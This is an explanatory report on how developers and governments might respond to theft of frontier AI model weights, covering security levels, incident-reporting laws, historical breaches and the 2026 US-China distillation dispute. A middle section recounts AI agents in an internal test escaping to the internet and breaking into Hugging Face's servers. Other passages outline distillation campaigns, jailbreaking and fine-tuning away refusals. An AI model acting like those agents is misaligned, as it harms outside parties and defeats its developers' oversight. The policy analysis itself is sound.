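# How a developer or government responds after discovering that frontier AI weights have been stolen

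## What is stolen when a frontier model's weights are stolen?

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its day. Training produces its weights, a large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone who has the file containing the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model without the developer's help. Weight theft means copying that file without the developer's permission. The developer still has its own copy but cannot get the stolen one back. Once a rival state has the file, the developer cannot use a court order to retrieve it or a software update to disable it.

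Security specialists have written a lot about how to prevent the theft of model weights, but much less about the months after a theft. The choices the developer or its government makes in those months could shape AI development as much as anything the thief does with the weights. American officials worry most about theft by a rival state, especially China.

### A small file that costs a great deal to make

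In a study of how to protect weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. A portable drive from an electronics shop can hold a couple of terabytes. Producing the weights is far more expensive than copying them. RAND cited estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains and runs these models), at a reported cost of $78 million, and that Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Budgets have grown since those models were trained. In its proposals for regulating advanced AI, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) mentions a threshold of more than $1 billion a year in research and development spending.

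The money spent on a frontier model goes to computing power, data and a long process of trial and error over training methods. RAND singled out the weights because they are the product of all three. A rival with a copy can skip everything it would need to reproduce them from scratch. According to RAND, the rival would need only two other things to use the copy: the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and computing power for inference, which means running the finished model. The rival might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. In 2024 RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

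### What a copy lets its holder do

Someone who has the stolen weights can run the model privately. The developer has no account or logs to check for patterns of suspicious requests, and cannot cut off their access.

The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a task such as military planning. It can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, as Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, warned in the talk *Security*. Much of what makes a commercial model safe to offer comes from classifiers, separate programs that block harmful questions and answers, which are not part of the weights. In summer 2026, for example, Anthropic's Fable 5 model was on general sale, while its Mythos 5 model was open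 only to invited organisations because of its skill at hacking. The two models differed in how much the classifiers around them blocked. Their weights were identical, according to the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so a thief who took Fable 5's weights would also have had Mythos 5's.

The most valuable use of stolen weights may be AI research. Banerjee's post *Why Steal Model Weights?* sees little profit in selling access to a stolen model, since a state with fewer chips could not match the developer's prices. It puts more emphasis on models that a developer uses internally and has not released. In Banerjee's hypothetical, such a model makes its owner's AI research five times as fast, and a thief could use it to speed up its own research by a similar amount. Unreleased models of this kind exist. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger model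 that it had no plans to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A stolen model may therefore be more capable than any the developer has released.

### What a copy lacks

A copy of the weights is one finished model. It does not come with the training methods, the data, the staff who know what failed and why, or the chips, and it does not include the next model. Banerjee thinks that the weights alone reveal the architecture and not much else about how the developer works. The exception would be a model that had itself trained on the developer's internal documents, because the thief could then question it about them. (A reader replying to the post doubted that current models have such material in their training data.)

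This limits what the thief gains. Suppose the victim's best model is eight months ahead of the thief's, both sides improve at the same steady pace, and the thief copies the victim's best model today. The lead drops to zero, then grows by a month every month as the victim builds better models while the thief still has the same stolen one. After eight months, the thief's own work has caught up with the stolen model and the lead is back to eight months, so on these assumptions the thief's gain is temporary.

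A theft produces a lasting gain if the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research. If the thief covers those eight months of ground in four and then returns to its old pace, the lead stays at four months instead of eight. How much a theft matters therefore depends heavily on how useful the model is for building its successors and on whether the thief has enough chips to exploit it. China's developers have a limited supply of chips. The initial lead also matters. Banerjee points out that if models anyone can download are only a couple of months behind the frontier, frontier weights are worth little more than those models.

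### Secrets, distillation and open release

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods by which a developer trains its models. A thief who steals them must still train a model before it has anything to run, but it can reuse them for every later model. They are also much harder to guard than weights. They are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about a race between the United States and China, puts a month's most important insights at about one kilobyte and the weights at two terabytes. (Dean calls this a gap of around a million to one, but the two figures give about two billion to one.) The size of the weights helps the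 defender, because a large transfer is easier to notice or block. In practice, weights and secrets may well be stolen together, because an intruder who can reach the weights has probably reached many of the secrets too, as Banerjee remarks.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The copier asks a model many questions through its ordinary public service, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model gains some of the original's abilities, but the original's weights never leave the developer's computers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the copier gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement on tests of abilities such as coding and hacking. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three American agencies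 accused six China-based companies in September 2026 of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale.

Many news stories and official statements call distillation "model theft", which leads people to confuse it with weight theft. A headline saying that a Chinese company "stole" an American model nearly always refers to distillation. RAND's study of weight theft also lists distillation among the attacks it covers, on the grounds that mimicking a model is a way to get at what its weights contain. But a developer whose model has been distilled is in a much better position than one whose weights have been stolen. It still controls the service the copier depends on, so it can close accounts, limit what the answers reveal and release a better model to customers it has checked.

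Closing off distillation may make weight theft more likely. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make the other routes more expensive, according to ai.rud.is's description of its risk report.

An open release gives out the same file that a theft would take, but the developer chooses to publish it and everyone gets it. Chinese developers have widely adopted this practice, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes. After an open release, guarding any particular copy is pointless. A stolen model gives one state a private advantage, which that state has reason to keep private. Banerjee notes that if the thief published the model or offered it as a service, the developer could easily recognise it, and the thief would then face diplomatic consequences.

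### Which attackers a laboratory can resist

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a laboratory can probably keep away from its weights. At SL1 the laboratory can stop amateurs, and at SL2 it can stop most professional hackers who have not singled it out. At SL3 it can stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. At SL4 it can stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, and at SL5 it can stop most of the few operations that the world's most capable states make their top priority. In Dean's summary of the scale, the attacker at SL3 has up to $1 million and about ten experienced people, the attacker at SL4 has up to $10 million and about a hundred, and the attacker at SL5 has up to $1 billion and about a thousand. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require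 help from the national security agencies.

Leading American developers seem to be near the middle of this scale. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most of them were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputes the assessments, saying that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. But in August, Anthropic's own risk report had already placed sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its current protections. It added that no frontier developer meets the standard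 of protecting against them. Whatever their exact grade, a determined state would therefore have a fair chance of stealing weights from any of these companies.

### The public record

As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that a state has stolen a leading developer's weights. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered: Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Anyone could download both from the open internet, so they provide little evidence of how a government reacts when only a rival has obtained the weights.

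Other incidents were similar but did not involve stolen weights. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 secret documents on chip design. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at outside data-labelling firms had been using its Mythos Preview model without permission. They had access for about two weeks but took no weights, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Officials and companies expect worse. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By November, developers were hiring from the intelligence services to defend themselves against foreign spies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight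 state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A victim may have kept a theft quiet or not noticed it.

### Direct effect and response effect

A theft can have direct effects, which occur because the thief runs, improves or deploys the stolen model, and response effects, which occur because the victim learns, or believes, that the theft happened.

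Suppose a state copies a model in March and the developer finds out in June. Over the spring, the direct effect of the theft is that the state's engineers remove the model's refusals and use it to look for weaknesses in foreign power grids. The response effect begins in June, when the developer, afraid of losing its lead, cuts the safety testing of its next model from three months to three weeks, and its government puts the laboratory under guard. Anything the rival state does in reply is also part of the response effect. A theft has no response effect if nobody discovers it, but a false alarm has one even though nothing was stolen.

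The shortened testing makes this example a race, a competition in which each side gives up caution for speed because it fears the other will get there first. Some responses would not contribute to a race. For example, a developer can improve security for the next model's weights without shortening its testing.

A victim has four possible responses. The developer could speed up its work to restore the lead. The government could take over the laboratories or impose a lockdown, meaning strict state security with clearances, isolation from outside networks and limits on staff and publication. It could retaliate against the thief, or it could seek an agreement with the thief on how both sides develop AI. A government might well try several of these at once, though they interfere with each other. Thiergart expects that dividing up information, as secret government programmes do, would cause prohibitive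 productivity losses at AI companies, which would make it hard for them to speed up their work. A government that has just retaliated against a rival will also find it harder to negotiate with that rival.

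## How does a victim find out, and what does it do first?

A victim can act only on what it believes about a theft, and it may find out late, know only part of what happened, or be wrong. The government could know the same night if the developer's staff catch the copying in progress, but there is no response to a theft that nobody notices.

### Four cases

The victim is in the best position if it notices the theft at once. At 10 megabits per second, a rate that might pass unnoticed in a big company's traffic, the two terabytes in Dean's estimate would take about 18 days to send. A developer that spots the transfer in the first week can cut it off and leave the thief with a fragment that will not run. If the whole file has already gone, the developer still knows which model the thief has and how long the thief has had it. Its security staff close the route, cancel stolen passwords and keys,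 save the logs and check what else the intruder reached. Its managers can warn the government before the thief has had time to adapt the model.

A victim may instead find out months later, because spies try to avoid detection. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software from March 2020, and nobody exposed it until December. The victim might learn of an old theft from an informant, an intercepted message or a rival's sudden progress. Sudden progress is weak evidence, because the rival may have distilled the model or done good work of its own. An informant may give better evidence, but the government often cannot publish it without exposing the informant.

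Late discovery also makes the loss harder to measure. Take the earlier example of an eight-month lead that a theft cuts to zero. If the victim finds out after three months, the lead has grown back to three months, unless the thief has used the model to speed up its own research or has come back for a newer one. The victim probably cannot rule out either. It has to search its records for signs that any model trained since the break-in was also stolen, and until the search ends it may well assume the worst.

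If the victim never notices the theft, it plans as though it still had its lead. It might use several months of that lead for safety testing, a delay it would not have risked if it had known. The route the thief used also stays open. A thief that copies each new model as it appears can keep the lead close to zero indefinitely, as long as it keeps the copies to itself.

In the remaining case, the victim suspects a theft that did not happen. It takes the same first steps as it would after a real theft, because it cannot yet tell the difference. Disproving the theft is hard because copying a file leaves the original in place, and the logs may be missing or may not go back far enough. Someone eventually has to decide whether to assume the theft happened. A government that assumes it did will respond as it would to a real theft, which makes false alarms a useful test of the response effect.

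### Attribution and the Hugging Face intrusion

A victim may know that someone broke in but not who did it. A July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts openly published models and datasets, is a well-documented example of how attribution can proceed, although the intruders were AI agents and it was not a weight theft.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion early the next week and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the agents. The company suggested it might have been a commercial model whose user had got round its safeguards, or an unrestricted open-weight model.

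Neither was right. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and on 21 July, ten days after the agents got in, the company announced that its own models had done it during an internal test. OpenAI had held some of the evidence since late May, when one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what that meant.

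Hugging Face learned who was responsible because the company behind the incident had the records, looked at them and chose to publish. A state that had stolen a model would also have the records, but it would have strong reasons to keep them secret. The developer's logs would show nothing the thief did after the theft, so the victim would depend on traces left during the break-in and on whatever its government's intelligence agencies knew. Those agencies might be confident they knew who did it but be unable to show their evidence to the public, or even to the developer.

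### Who must be told

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The definition covers the theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If a rival state copies a model and runs it quietly without injuring anyone, the developer has nothing to report. The 24-hour deadline for cases of imminent danger does not obviously close this gap, because it also applies to critical safety incidents, which exclude thefts that have not yet hurt anyone.

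New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same condition of death or injury but a shorter deadline of 72 hours, starting when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Earlier New York State Senate wording counted the theft of weights as an incident in itself if there was demonstrable evidence that it had increased the risk of critical harm. That wording would probably have covered a case in which a rival state obtained a stolen frontier model.

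The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers weight theft even if it injures nobody. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the code, like SB 53, sets deadlines by severity. Companies that sign the code commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that their model was involved. The code lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of such a breach. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. An American developer that signed could therefore have to report a theft that injured nobody to the AI Office, but not to California or New York.

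American securities rules protect investors, so disclosure depends on an incident's financial importance, not on whether anyone was injured. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require a listed company to disclose a cyber incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. It would struggle to argue that the theft of a model that cost a billion dollars to build was immaterial, though it could point out that it still has the model and all its customers. The Attorney General can postpone disclosure on grounds of national security or public safety, at first for up to 30 days and in extraordinary cases for about four months. Companies without publicly traded shares generally fall outside the rule.

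A securities filing is public, so the thief can read it too. Reports under the two state laws are exempt from public records requests, and state officials may pass them to the federal government. The federal government has a broader law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out in June that it still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

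The Hugging Face intrusion was an early test of SB 53. A state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reported. The Institute for Law & AI found that three of the law's four categories of incident did not apply and that the fourth, on models that deceive their developers, was doubtful. One of the categories requires harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The institute called that an exceptionally high bar for a reporting duty that imposes little burden, and said governments would surely want the information before mass harm occurred. The same objection applies to weight theft, because a warning is most useful before anyone is hurt.

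There is some pressure to strengthen California's AI rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out SB 53, lists getting fuller reports of serious incidents among California's remaining tasks. OpenAI now wants a tougher law too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

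### Reasons for silence and for disclosure

For now, a developer in the United States may have a good deal of choice about whom to tell, and it can tell its government and nobody else.

A developer has commercial reasons to keep a theft quiet, since customers may leave and investors may sue. It also has security reasons, because the intruder would learn from an announcement that the break-in had been discovered, perhaps before investigators know how far it went. Telling the government carries a different risk, because officials may respond by imposing tighter state security on the company. Some executives also doubt that they would get much in return. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, they describe the help that military investigators give companies against foreign spies as often one-sided.

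In July 2024 Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. Executives told staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data had been taken. The loss was much smaller than a theft of weights would be, but it shows that a company's decision to report a breach can depend on its guess about who the intruder was.

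The best argument for disclosure is that the same intruder may be inside other companies. In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. Five days later it revealed that they had got in through the SolarWinds updates, which had also given them access to several American government agencies. If FireEye had kept the theft private, those agencies might have gone on installing the updates.

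A theft may also be hard to keep secret, and a company that expects the news to come out may prefer to announce it first. OpenAI had no reporting duty under SB 53 in July 2026, but by the time it went public, Hugging Face had already published its findings, gone to law enforcement and hired forensic specialists. Executives at other AI companies demanded more detail from OpenAI within days, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web, and may have been encouraged by it.

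### Google in China, January 2010

Google is the best-known example of a technology company publicly disclosing theft by foreign hackers. In mid-December 2009 it detected an attack on its corporate systems, part of a campaign that the security company McAfee later named Operation Aurora. On 12 January 2010 its chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced in a blog post that the attack had come from China and that the intruders had taken intellectual property. They had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, which Google was notifying. Drummond added that one of the attackers' main aims seemed to be reading the email of Chinese human rights activists.

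He did not directly accuse the Chinese government, but he announced in the same post that Google would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant closing the site. In March Google began sending its mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong, and it lost most of its share of the Chinese search market over the following years. US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton publicly called on China to investigate. That February, the *Washington Post* reported that Google had also asked the National Security Agency (NSA) for help with its defences. Over the next few years, Google rebuilt its internal network so that connecting from a company office no longer gave a computer any extra access.

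Even an unusually frank victim may leave out the part of a breach that matters most to its government. Google's disclosure was incomplete. Three years after the event, in 2013, Ellen Nakashima reported in the *Washington Post*, citing current and former officials, that the hackers had also reached a database of court orders for surveillance of Google accounts, which could have shown China which of its agents the United States was watching.

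The case has an obvious weakness as a guide to weight theft, because Google was already unhappy about censorship in China and the intrusion may have been the trigger for leaving rather than the main reason. Google still responded to the theft by changing its relations with the suspected country, at considerable cost to itself, and there is no sign that it hurried its products in reply. But nobody at the time thought the stolen code would let a Chinese company overtake Google within months, whereas a developer that had lost its best model might well fear that.

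### The NSA's stolen tools, 2016–2017

The second precedent is closer in one respect, because the stolen material was itself dangerous. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering stolen NSA hacking tools. One of the agency's most valuable tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in the *Washington Post* in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. The agency warned the company after learning of the theft.

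Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017 without naming the source of its information. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that used the tool to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service's hospital and other trusts, according to the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry, though no one has shown that it carried out the original theft.

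The warning partly worked. Anyone who installed the patch in the 59 days before WannaCry was protected against the way it spread, and the NSA achieved this without admitting anything in public. But many organisations had not installed it, and others ran old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported and patched only after the attack had begun. The patch also ruined the NSA's own tool. That may help to explain why seven months passed between the Shadow Brokers' first appearance and the patch, though the agency has never said when it realised that EternalBlue was among its losses.

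### Limiting the damage

A developer whose weights have been stolen could similarly make the stolen copy less useful by protecting the people and systems that the thief might use it against. This kind of damage limitation is easy to overlook when the other options are speeding up or retaliating.

The first step is to warn those at risk, including other developers, whom the same intruder may have breached, and the operators of power grids, hospitals and other systems that a model skilled at hacking could attack. A warning can be private, as the NSA's was. FireEye went further in 2020 and published more than 300 countermeasures that other companies could use to detect or block its stolen tools. Nobody could write an equivalent list for a frontier model, because it can look for flaws that nobody has found yet instead of relying on a fixed set of tools.

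Because the victim still has the model, it can use its own copy to search widely used software for flaws, find many of those that the thief's copy would find, and report them to the companies that can fix them. OpenAI did this on a small scale after the Hugging Face intrusion. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had told a software supplier about the previously unknown flaw its models had exploited, and about further flaws the models found in the same product during the review. It also said it was notifying the owners of other services whose accounts the models had entered.

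After finding a flaw, defenders still have to patch every affected system, because the thief needs only one that is unpatched. WannaCry spread through computers that had not received an available patch. The thief may also infer from a rush of patches that the victim has discovered the theft. How much time defenders have depends largely on how early the victim discovers it.

Defenders also need to use the model themselves, and safeguards can block their work. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intruders' activity with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. A thief with stolen weights would face no filters. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for approved defenders doing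 security work. After a weight theft, a developer might have to do the same for thousands of organisations within weeks. Each new user would be another possible route for misuse or distillation. That risk matters less once a rival has the weights, but others might still want them.

Protecting others does not require the developer to cut its safety testing, so it need not speed up a race and could even slow the developer down. After its July incident, OpenAI accepted tighter controls that slowed its research, locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. But no rival had obtained a copy of anything, so OpenAI was under less pressure to move quickly than the victim of a real theft might feel. Patches and warnings would also do little about a thief that used the model for its own AI research.

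## How has the United States responded to the copying of its AI models so far?

No government has publicly had to respond to a confirmed theft of frontier weights. The closest case is the dispute over distillation that ran through 2026, in which American developers and officials accused Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American models.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* traces the suspicion of copying to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which seemed to rival OpenAI's reasoning model at a reported training cost of about $6 million. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.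 The developers did not publish detailed evidence until a year later.

### The developers' evidence and defences

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to bypass its access restrictions and collect its models' outputs. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models, including one with 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

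MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek is the best known of the three in Washington, but its share was about one per cent of the total. Even 150,000 exchanges is far more than the roughly 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic treats as one sign of a successful attack. The companies wanted examples of reasoning, coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which gave it scores it could use to train its own model.

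Anthropic said it had identified all three companies with high confidence. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. It could do this because a copier has to send repeated requests to the developer's own service, which records each one. Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

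Anthropic first responded with technical defences. It built systems to recognise patterns of distillation, tightened checks on the kinds of account that copiers most often faked, and began changing its products so that their answers would be less useful for training other models. These defences have limits. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers, and new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Anthropic was still adding defences in October, when it stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which had helped copiers extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

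A copier banned by one developer can move to another, so developers benefit from warning each other. They can do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. But Bloomberg reported in April that sharing through the Forum remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed competitors to tell each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says narrow exchanges of security information are probably lawful, but expects cautious company lawyers to restrict them until the government issues guidance. The same uncertainty could slow a developer that wanted to warn its competitors about someone who had stolen its weights, though the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said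 in 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of ordinary cybersecurity information.

### April: a memorandum, a bill and a message to Beijing

The White House responded two months after Anthropic, on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. In the passages that LatestLY's *US Flags Industrial-scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* quotes, he accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He said they used proxy accounts and jailbreaking (wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions), neither of which involves a model's weights.

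Kratsios promised that the government would tell American companies who was copying their models and how, help the companies coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the copiers accountable. Only the last commitment could hurt copiers, and it specified no penalty. Lawfare called the list underwhelming. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged the government to add specific ways of holding copiers accountable and to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

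A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which goes further. According to Just Security, the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign companies that had extracted abilities from American models, whoever had sold them fraudulent accounts, and any government that had helped. The executive branch would then publish a list of attackers, and officials would vote on whether to add each one to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply controlled technology to anyone on the Entity List. The president could also freeze the attackers' assets but would not have to, which leaves room to bargain with a company that agrees to stop. The full House and the Senate still had to approve the bill.

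In the same week, on 24 April, the State Department reportedly told its staff abroad to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American claims groundless and a smear on China's AI industry, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington said China attached great importance to intellectual property.

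### July: the accusation against Moonshot

On 15 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and promised to publish the weights soon afterwards. Independent rankings put it among the top three models in the world, according to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. A week later Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary U.S. technology" by covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Chow (2026) wrote in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*.

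Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called the alleged distillation a "heist", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Uren was certain that the administration would put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. Zhou reported that by mid-October it had not listed any Chinese companies over distillation.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot employee Randy Xian responded to the US accusation of IP theft with sarcasm, saying that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Several AI researchers called the accusation reckless or political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

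Xian's dates rule out the idea that Moonshot built K3 on Fable's outputs from the beginning, but those outputs could still have made a smaller contribution. Developers usually add distilled examples after the main training run, and MiniMax had needed only a day to redirect its traffic towards a new Claude model. The dates also don't refute a broader allegation by three federal agencies, which said in September that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable, to train K3 and its predecessor K2.

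### How much ability did the copying pass on?

Almost everyone agrees that Chinese companies distilled American models, but there is disagreement about how much it helped. The three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. Anthropic attributed the companies' fast progress "in significant part" to abilities taken from American models. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it supports chip controls and has argued that China's progress does not show that the controls fail.

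Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI says that Chinese companies have distilled its models, and it would benefit from attributing their success to copying. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also considers the effect of distillation overstated, and thinks that changes in how developers train models are making it less important. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), NSTM-4 conceded that distilled models do not fully match the originals, although they can come close on selected tests at a lower cost.

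Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company gained by copying a model. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled examples, and only the copier has what it needs to do that. The published numbers of exchanges measure how hard a company tried, but they are weak evidence of what it gained. So the American government chose its response without a reliable public estimate of the loss. After a weight theft, a government would be just as unsure how much the stolen model was speeding up the thief's research.

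### September: six companies named, and a Chinese warning

The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made their claims in an advisory published on 8 September. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies in Anthropic's disclosure. According to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026), they listed which American models each company had copied, alleging, for example, that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. They also disputed the best-known figure in the debate, DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the cost of data acquired by distillation.

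The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role. According to CyberScoop, they thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the copying but did not direct it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they considered Beijing probably aware of it.

Although the accusation was strong, the agencies' advice was defensive. They told developers to detect and limit distillation, alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with each other. AFCEA reports that CISA suggested making the alterations subtle so that the copier learns less from them. But a developer that mistakes an honest user for a copier will give that user worse answers. The call for more sharing suggests that developers were still not telling each other enough seven months after Anthropic's disclosure.

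Within two weeks China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Just Security had considered in the spring how Beijing might respond to sanctions. American AI companies sell little in China, so punishing them would have little effect, and limiting exports of critical minerals would hurt the United States more. Some in China see the dispute as a pretext. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American measures as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation" and attributes them to unease about China's progress.

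### November: remote chips and Chinese models in American companies

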